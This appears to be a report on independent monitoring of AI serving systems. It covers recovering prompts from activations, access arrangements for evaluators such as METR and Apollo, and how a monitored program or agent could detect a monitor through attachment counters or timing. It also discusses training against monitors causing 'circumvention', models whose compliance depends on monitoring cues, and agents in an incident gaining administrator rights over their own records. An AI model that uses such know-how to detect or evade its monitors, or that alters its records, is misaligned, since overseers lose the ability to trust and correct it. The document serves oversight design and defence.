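Activations can contain the whole prompt, even though they look like anonymous numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. Random starting weights have zero probability of giving two prompts the same activations, and ordinary training does not lead to weights that do. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical embedding vectors.

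The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for different prompts with identical activations. They compared activations at the last token for 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches.

Their recovery method, SIPIT, works through a prompt one token at a time. The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. SIPIT therefore tries possible first tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose activations match the captured vector. It then adds candidates for the second token, and so on. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens needs at most

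T × V

trials. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients to choose promising candidates and tries about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The results on one A100 GPU were:

| Model | Test prompts | Recovered exactly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, compressed to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

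SIPIT recovered every GPT-2 prompt, including the tenth that were random tokens, so it was not just guessing likely sentences. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took over an hour on average.

SIPIT needs the activations at every position of one layer, the same data that an activation probe reads when it scores every token. It also needs a copy of the model, so a monitor without the weights could not use it, though it might train another program to guess text from activations. Recovery from the last token's activations alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, also starts from the activations at every position and treats efficient computation as the main difficulty.

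Prompt recovery is slow, which offers some protection for now. At Llama's rate of 55 seconds per token, recovering an 8,000-token prompt would take about five days on one GPU. Reading all of a service's traffic this way is therefore impractical, but someone could easily recover a few short prompts of interest. Adding a little noise to the activations would not prevent recovery, because SIPIT still works as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between two candidates.

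Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling users' text and should have the data protection duties that come with it. This is not a legal ruling, but anyone running a monitor would be wise to plan for those duties.

Exporting the model's output probabilities instead of its activations would not keep prompts private either. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recovering hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token over several steps. In one test, the method raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

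Scores from an activation probe are safer, but less so if the monitor receives one for every token. Identifying one token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,255 takes about 17 bits of information, and a 4-byte score has 32. Someone with the weights of both the model and the probe could try each candidate token and see which one produces the recorded score. Nikolaou and colleagues did not test this, and rounding differences might interfere. Reducing each score to 256 levels would leave around 500 candidates per token, but a language model could often pick the right one from context. A single rounded score for each request reveals far less, but gives the monitor less flexibility than token scores do.

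### Statistics without the text

Operators can have the same problem with their own data. In the vLLM forum thread *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, ManikandanB asked how to collect statistics for compressing a model to fewer bits. These statistics usually come from running a small set of sample texts through the model, but the samples may differ from what customers send. Another member suggested saving the tokens from live traffic and recomputing the activations later. ManikandanB was not allowed to keep customers' prompts or replies, and wanted only summary statistics, such as the largest and average value in each channel (one of the numbers that make up a layer's activations).

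The forum's automated assistant answered that vLLM did not seem to have a built-in way to do this. vLLM's hidden-state extraction doesn't meet the need, because it saves the activations themselves. The calculation is simple, however. For the largest value in channel j, the engine would update one number after each token:

mⱼ ← max(mⱼ, |hⱼ|)

A model with 36 layers of 4,096 channels has 147,456 of these numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 0.6 MB, however many requests the engine serves. A full capture of one long prompt takes up 2.4 GB.

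Totals can still reveal individual requests if a monitor reads them too often. Suppose it knows the average of some value after 99 requests and again after 100. It can then calculate the value for the last request exactly:

a₁₀₀ = 100 × average₁₀₀ − 99 × average₉₉

The engine should therefore release totals only once they cover many requests from many users. An independent monitor could use these totals to see whether a model's activations had shifted since evaluators tested it, but the monitor could not tell which request caused a shift or whether a change in traffic explained it.

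### Four arrangements

An operator can give a monitor access in several ways, and each involves a different balance between disclosure and trust.

| Arrangement | What the monitor sees | What the operator reveals | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events go to an outsider | Everything in each event, with a copy to re-examine later | Possibly prompts, model design and training methods, which a breach at the monitor could expose | The operator, by changing the software or leaving out machines |
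| Monitor works on site | Whatever the access rules and the operator's systems allow | Confidential material, to a few people under contract | The operator, by selecting or altering the records |
| Monitor's code runs in an attested enclave | Only the results that both sides agreed to release | Little beyond those results | The operator, by feeding in false events or leaving out machines; anyone who breaks the hardware |
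| Operator sends only scores | Numbers that the operator calculated | Least | The operator, by sending different numbers |

An enclave is a protected area of a machine whose memory the owner should not be able to read or change. The operator's software sends events in, the monitor's code analyses them, and attestation shows which code ran. This seems the best arrangement for activations, but the operator wants to review the code in case it leaks secrets, while the monitor may not want the operator to know exactly what it looks for. They could settle this by letting the operator set the output format, such as one yes-or-no flag per request, which cannot reveal much of a prompt, while the monitor keeps the weights of its activation probe private.

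None of the four can reveal a machine that the operator leaves out. Scores are the easiest to falsify because the operator both captures the data and calculates the scores.

A monitor can use different arrangements for different events. For the classifier check, the evaluator could receive a raw stream of request events with hashed identifiers, while the activations stay in the enclave. If the AI company rents its machines, the cloud provider could also host the monitor. Ansari describes proposals for cloud providers to keep records and verify claims for regulators. The provider controls the layer beneath the customer's software, so the monitor would be harder for the AI company to detach. This would help less where the AI company owns its data centres or the provider has a stake in the company.

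### What METR received in August 2026

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a recent example of on-site access without event points. METR relied mainly on two collections of text. One was a copy of the agents' message board, whose roughly 1.2 million entries METR assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

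Neither collection contained activations. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not run it to test whether it would behave the same way again. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and OpenAI gave METR free use of another model to analyse the transcripts. METR estimates that this analysis used about $400,000 of credit in six days.

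Event points could have filled some of the gaps. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An event point that recorded when each tool call ran would have made the reconstruction unnecessary.

The message board had a more serious weakness as evidence. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but said that by July 19 the agents had administrator rights on the computers that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. It is dangerous for either the monitor or the monitored system to have administrator rights, which is a strong reason to follow Dower's advice and copy records off the machine immediately.

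OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment and stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that when making some drafting and redaction decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to consider that risk.

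### Pledges since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

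Reports differ on whether METR may see customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, which affects what event points may send it. NDTV's story says all three are off limits, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic may remove them from published reports. METR could not receive events that give tensor dimensions under NDTV's account, but under UA.News' account it could use those events and leave the details out of its report. Either account should allow counts of requests and classifier results.

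In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the work: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. The list includes access to OpenAI's monitoring systems but does not mention letting assessors attach their own monitors.

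The work differs a good deal between the four:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It may sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's own monitoring records, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the inside of models and help monitor training runs.
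- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it describes in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

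Goodfire's work comes closest to monitoring through event points, since analysing a model's internals requires its activations. But OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Although Goodfire will publish some findings, its work is closer to an interpretability service than to independent oversight.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it is infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

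Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors have narrow assignments, can talk freely only to approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to messages and staff would help assessors find out what to look for, and an event stream could then help them check what they had been told, so neither can replace the other.

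### What the accord and the law require

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. As the companies describe it, the pledge concerns independent assessment in general and doesn't specify event-level access, so a company could meet it by letting an auditor read documents and exported logs.

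The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the model's programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. Companies that refuse can face fines.

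That wording is probably broad enough for the Commission to ask for activations or a record of events during an evaluation. But the Act does not mention event points or require developers to build them, and the power to evaluate a model in specific circumstances is different from a right to monitor it continuously. Ansari also notes that the Act's computation threshold for systemic risk counts only training, not running the model.

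A law that requires audits, such as Illinois's, does not by itself determine what an auditor may attach to a running system. A law meant to provide event-level access would have to specify the events and who may receive them, and require the operator to keep the event points working in new versions of its software. Without that last requirement, an operator could comply on the day of the audit and remove the event points in the next release.

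### Operators' objections

Operators have strong security reasons to limit a monitor's access. An outside monitor with tracing rights on thousands of servers would attract attackers, who could use those rights to read customers' conversations. If the monitor also had a hook inside the serving process, they could take the weights. Operators can reduce this risk by allowing only reviewed eBPF programs and fixed event fields, and by keeping activations inside the enclave, but they can't remove it because every extra privileged component may have bugs. A monitor should therefore request only the rights it needs to answer its question, even if the operator is willing to grant more.

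Recording request events should slow a service by only a small fraction of a per cent, so cost is a weaker objection to it than to capturing activations. If activation capture slowed every server by 6%, a company with 10,000 GPUs would need roughly 600 more to serve the same traffic. Capturing on one server in twenty would reduce the average slowdown to 0.3%, but the monitor would have to make sure that the operator did not send sensitive requests to the other nineteen. Staff time is a further expense, because someone has to explain the records to the monitor, review its code and investigate its alarms.

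Trade secrets have caused the most difficulty in negotiations. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal secrets, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Separating access from publication addresses much of this concern, because an evaluator can see confidential material, publish its conclusions, and say where redactions weaken the evidence.

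The conflict is harder to resolve when the secret is evidence of risk. For example, Apollo will study, among other things, whether a model's reasoning about undermining its developers would be detectable. The answer may depend on how much of that reasoning the model does in readable text rather than in its activations, which the architecture affects. An evaluator that cannot see the architecture may have to accept the company's word on a point that matters to its conclusion.

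## When the monitored system can tell that it is watched

An operator that allows an independent monitor knows it is there, and the monitored program can often detect it too. An intruder on the machine, or an AI agent running code there, might also detect it. If any of them acts differently while a monitor is attached, the recorded events will be accurate but won't represent what happens when no monitor is attached. Part of this risk comes from the attachment counter, which keeps the overhead of idle event points low.

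### Why a cheap event point reveals the monitor

A program reads the attachment counter to avoid preparing arguments that no tracer will receive, and this also shows whether a tracer is attached. *selftests/bpf*, which added a file of USDT macros to the Linux kernel's tests, describes the check as showing whether an event point is "actively observed". PyTorch's macro for the same check is `TORCH_SDT_IS_ENABLED`.

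Bitcoin Core, a widely used program for taking part in the bitcoin network, originally prepared the arguments for an event point every time it reached one. 0xB10C (2022), in *tracing*, proposed preparing them only when the counter was above zero, which would save work for the vast majority of users, who never trace the program. Another contributor counted the instructions executed at each event point.

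| Event | Before the change | After, with no tracer | After, with a tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction rejected | 250 | 3 | 254 |
| Transaction removed from the waiting pool | 136 | 7 | 146 |
| Cache flushed | 95 | 2 | 98 |
| Coin added to the cache | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Bitcoin Core's *trace.h* (2025) shows that the gated version was in the program's source by early 2025. Gating cut the work done at idle event points to almost nothing, but it widened the difference between monitored and unmonitored operation. Before the change, a rejected transaction took 250 instructions with or without a tracer. Afterwards, it took about 85 times as many with a tracer as without one. 0xB10C also added two tests that normally pass but fail if a tracer attaches to them, to confirm that the program skips the work when no tracer is attached. The tests are harmless, but they show how easily a program's result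 can depend on whether it is monitored.

The program could tell from the counter that someone was attached, but not who or how many. When a reviewer attached a second tracer to the same event point, the value stayed at 1, and it returned to 0 only after both tracers had detached.

An evaluator who attaches a monitor only during a test is therefore examining a slightly different program from the one customers use. Reviewers can limit this difference by requiring that code which runs only when the counter is above zero does nothing except prepare arguments and report the event. Bitcoin Core's standard macro follows this pattern. But its developers can also check the counter without the macro, so a reviewer would have to read the code in each place where they do.

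### Why Python has no flag for audited mode

When Dower designed Python's audit hooks, he rejected a flag that would have let programs detect that they were running in an "audited" mode, because he knew of no legitimate reason for a program to behave differently when hooks are present. Python therefore gives programs no way to check for them.

Programs can legitimately check for a tracer to save work, and attachment counters exist for that purpose. Dower tried to make the check unnecessary by limiting arguments to existing data where possible and keeping the calls so fast that programs would gain nothing by skipping them. Anyone who adds a slow hook is responsible for making it faster. PyTorch's profiler instead provides a fast check. A copy of its source code on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, contains a global flag that shows whether the profiler is on, which reduces latency, according to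 a comment in the code.

One objection to Dower's decision is that it is security by obscurity, which protects a system only while attackers don't know about it. He accepted the description but called it irrelevant. He wrote that obscurity is a problem only when nothing else protects the system, and he strongly recommended it as a first step. That is a reasonable answer for Python, where programs cannot remove a hook and administrators can copy the logs elsewhere. The answer is weaker for an independent monitor, because the machine's owner controls many of those protections.

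Dower also admitted that a program could still detect hooks through side-channel analysis, which uses indirect effects such as timing. USDT event points have the same weakness even without a counter, because an event takes far longer when a tracer is attached.

Leaving out the flag is still worthwhile. If a framework offers one, engineers will use it for innocent reasons, and a reviewer may struggle to tell those uses from harmful ones. Code that measures timing to look for a monitor has few innocent explanations, so an auditor who found it would have much stronger evidence.

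### Who might act on the knowledge

Dower had intruders in mind. To avoid notice, an intruder would need to know whether a monitor was attached and which actions it reported. An intruder who knew this could wait or do something else without any special rights, while altering the records would require administrator rights or control of the monitored process. In PEP 551, Dower noted that attackers prefer tools already installed on a machine, because administrators expect log messages from those tools and tend to ignore them. He suggested that administrators could install the audited version of Python under its ordinary name, so that the name doesn't reveal the extra auditing. Hiding the auditing this way takes little effort and harms nobody with a right to use the machine.

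An operator learns almost nothing from the counter, because it has already signed an agreement with the monitor, granted the access and perhaps reviewed the monitor's code. It can also change nearly everything, including the software, its settings and which machine handles a request. But it may not know which period or which requests the monitor will examine. If evaluators always attach for the first week of every quarter, even honest engineers might postpone risky experiments until the second week, and the evaluators would see a service run more carefully than usual.

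A model that produces only text cannot read a counter, because it computes each token from only its weights and the text so far. It could learn about monitoring only if the prompt, a document it reads or its training data mentioned it, and it could respond only by writing something different. Such a mention can still change a model's behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports on test models whose compliance came to depend on a stated cue that they were monitored. Because the researchers built the models to study this behaviour, the result shows that it can occur, but not how common it is in ordinary models.

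An agent that can run code usually does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment separate from the serving engine. To read the engine's counter, the agent would need its code to be on the same machine as the engine and permission to read the engine's memory. It might more easily notice a monitor inside its own sandbox. To change the evidence, it would need write access to the records, which is a realistic concern because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had write access to their own message board.

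Operators can address much of this with ordinary security measures, such as separate machines and limited permissions, without knowing whether an agent wants to avoid monitoring.

### When the monitor's score feeds back into training

A model can come to satisfy a monitor without any information about it. This can happen when developers use the monitor's score in training, for example as a penalty:

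reward = task reward − λ × monitor's score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Training favours changes to the weights that raise the reward. The monitor's score falls when behaviour improves, but also when bad behaviour takes a form the monitor doesn't detect, and the penalty shrinks either way. Suppose a monitor detects nine out of ten equally common kinds of bad answer. Training against it may remove those nine and leave the tenth. The monitor, which caught 90% of bad answers before training, would then catch almost none of those that remain.

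A penalised model may stop mentioning a behaviour in its written reasoning while continuing it, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025). Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it held up.

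This can happen without the developers or the model intending it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call it "circumvention" because the more common term, "obfuscation", suggests an intent to conceal, and they did not want to attribute intentions to the procedure that adjusts the weights.

A monitor can remain useful after a model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models became more honest when trained against continually updated activation probes, and that a new probe could still detect the property afterwards. According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), whether a probe remains useful depends on the training method. Fel and colleagues found that an old probe could stop working on the trained model, but a newly fitted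 one recovered the information in most settings.

The damage may also be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) put three test models through another stage of training, which restored most or all of the information a monitor could get from the models' written reasoning.

These results make it hard to justify a blanket ban on using monitors in training, but they give less support to relying on the same monitor before and after that training. The largest models that Fel and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. An independent monitor also needs labelled examples and fresh activations to fit a new probe, and the operator controls access to the activations.

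### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against circumvention is to keep the independent monitor's scores out of training, but developers then lose a signal that could have improved the model. The separation is also hard to maintain because the scores can affect training indirectly. If an operator trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it has selected partly for the monitor's mistakes. Deleting flagged conversations from the next set of training data could have a similar effect.

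A practical compromise would let the operator train against its own monitors, while the independent monitor reports written findings instead of a score for each conversation. Engineers would have less detail, so they would take longer to fix problems. The independent monitor should also be trained on different labelled examples from the operator's monitors. If they make the same mistakes, training against one will probably weaken the other. At the start of each run, the training framework could report which scoring programs contribute to the reward. Whoever runs the independent monitor could then check that it was not among them, if the report was genuine.

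If the monitored system can see whether a monitor is attached, the most direct remedy is to keep one attached to every machine at all times. The counter then has the same value everywhere, so the system can't use it to tell which machines an evaluator is studying. Operators who aren't being audited could attach a hook that discards its events. At 0.2% overhead for request events, a company with 10,000 GPUs would lose the capacity of about 20. Capturing activations on every machine would use far more capacity.

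Permanent attachment also makes a small counting error less likely. According to *selftests/bpf*, a monitor that attaches just after the program has checked the counter can miss one event, which the kernel developers expect tracers to tolerate. A monitor that stays attached runs this risk only once, instead of every time it reattaches.

Developers can also prepare arguments whether or not a monitor has attached. The Bitcoin Core figures suggest that this takes little time for the events that matter most to oversight. Ten events of 250 instructions each add 2,500 instructions per decode step, which take 0.8 microseconds at 3 billion instructions per second, or less than 0.01% of a 10 ms step. Developers could therefore leave out the counter for request identifiers and token counts. *selftests/bpf* describes event points without counters as common where the arguments are already available.

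The conflict arises only for arguments that take a lot of work to compute, such as a checkpoint's hash. The framework can compute the hash every time, even when nobody wants it, or compute it only when someone does, which reveals the monitoring. For a checkpoint saved once an hour, always computing the hash seems better, though it still doesn't hide the extra time an attached event spends in the kernel.

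A monitor can also keep its choice of events private. Several event points may share one attachment counter, so a program that reads the counter can detect only that someone has attached to at least one of them. The drawback is that the program then prepares the arguments for all of them. Sharing a counter conceals little from an operator that reviews the monitor's eBPF programs before loading them. The monitor can hide its choice from the operator better by collecting a broad, agreed set of events and choosing later which ones to analyse. That requires more storage, and more confidential data leaves the operator's control.

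To protect records from an agent, the monitor should collect them outside any machine the agent can use. The serving engine is a good place to record what the model wrote and which tools it asked for, and a separate network device can record what the sandbox sent. But collecting records from outside the sandbox loses context. For example, the network device may record that a file left the sandbox without recording which command created it. Some event points inside the sandbox are therefore useful, as long as they send their events elsewhere immediately. The operator also has to maintain the extra machines and connections.

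Finally, if no events arrive for ten minutes, there must be a way to tell whether there were no requests or the monitor stopped working. The regular event totals that reveal lost events can also serve as a heartbeat, a sign that the monitoring software is still running. This fits PEP 551, in which Dower ranked detecting attempts to bypass detection above detecting misuse itself.

Heartbeats take up almost no bandwidth, but someone has to investigate when they stop. If 10,000 machines each restart once a month, there will be about 330 interruptions a day. Operators could announce planned restarts and have the monitor match them to the gaps, leaving fewer to investigate. A heartbeat shows only that the monitoring software and its connection are working, not that every request reaches an event point. To test that, the monitor could send its own requests through the public service and check that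 the matching events arrive. The test would be stronger if the operator couldn't recognise the monitor's accounts.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Several of these defences work better if some details of the monitoring are secret. But outsiders have good reason to distrust secret monitoring, because they cannot check how often it raises false alarms, whether it collects more than it should, or whether it examined anything at all. Users also have a fair claim to know that someone may analyse their conversations.

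Cryptographers faced a similar problem and generally settled on publishing a system's design and keeping only the key secret. A monitor could likewise publish the full list of event points, the arguments each one carries, the code that collects them and the rules for who may see the results. Other researchers could then find paths that the event points miss, as they did with Linux Security Modules. The monitor would keep its sampling key, test accounts and activation probe weights private.

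Publishing the design gives some help to an intruder, who could learn which actions produce events. But an intruder can already find much of this in open-source code, and anyone with a program file can list its USDT event points. An undiscovered gap in coverage seems more damaging, because it affects every operator that uses the same software.

The parts of the monitoring method that are kept private also need some scrutiny. A second evaluator could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions. The monitor could also publish a hash of October's sampling key on 1 October and reveal the key in November. Anyone with the records could then confirm that the monitor had followed its own sampling rule rather than picking requests to suit a conclusion. The monitor would need a new key each month, because revealing a key also reveals which requests were sampled.

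Activation probes are harder to open to outside scrutiny. If a monitor publishes a probe's weights, developers can train against the probe, perhaps without meaning to. If it publishes only an accuracy figure, outsiders have to trust its choice of test examples. The monitor could replace each probe after about a year and then publish the old one with its test examples. Researchers would learn about the probe's mistakes late, but still in time to judge past findings.

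Hiding the existence of monitoring is the least useful kind of secrecy. The operator already knows about it, and future models may learn from their training data about public announcements such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. A general statement that any request may be monitored does not help a model or an agent identify which requests are. Evaluators should use the same text in monitored and unmonitored sessions, because a notice that appears only in monitored sessions would give them away.
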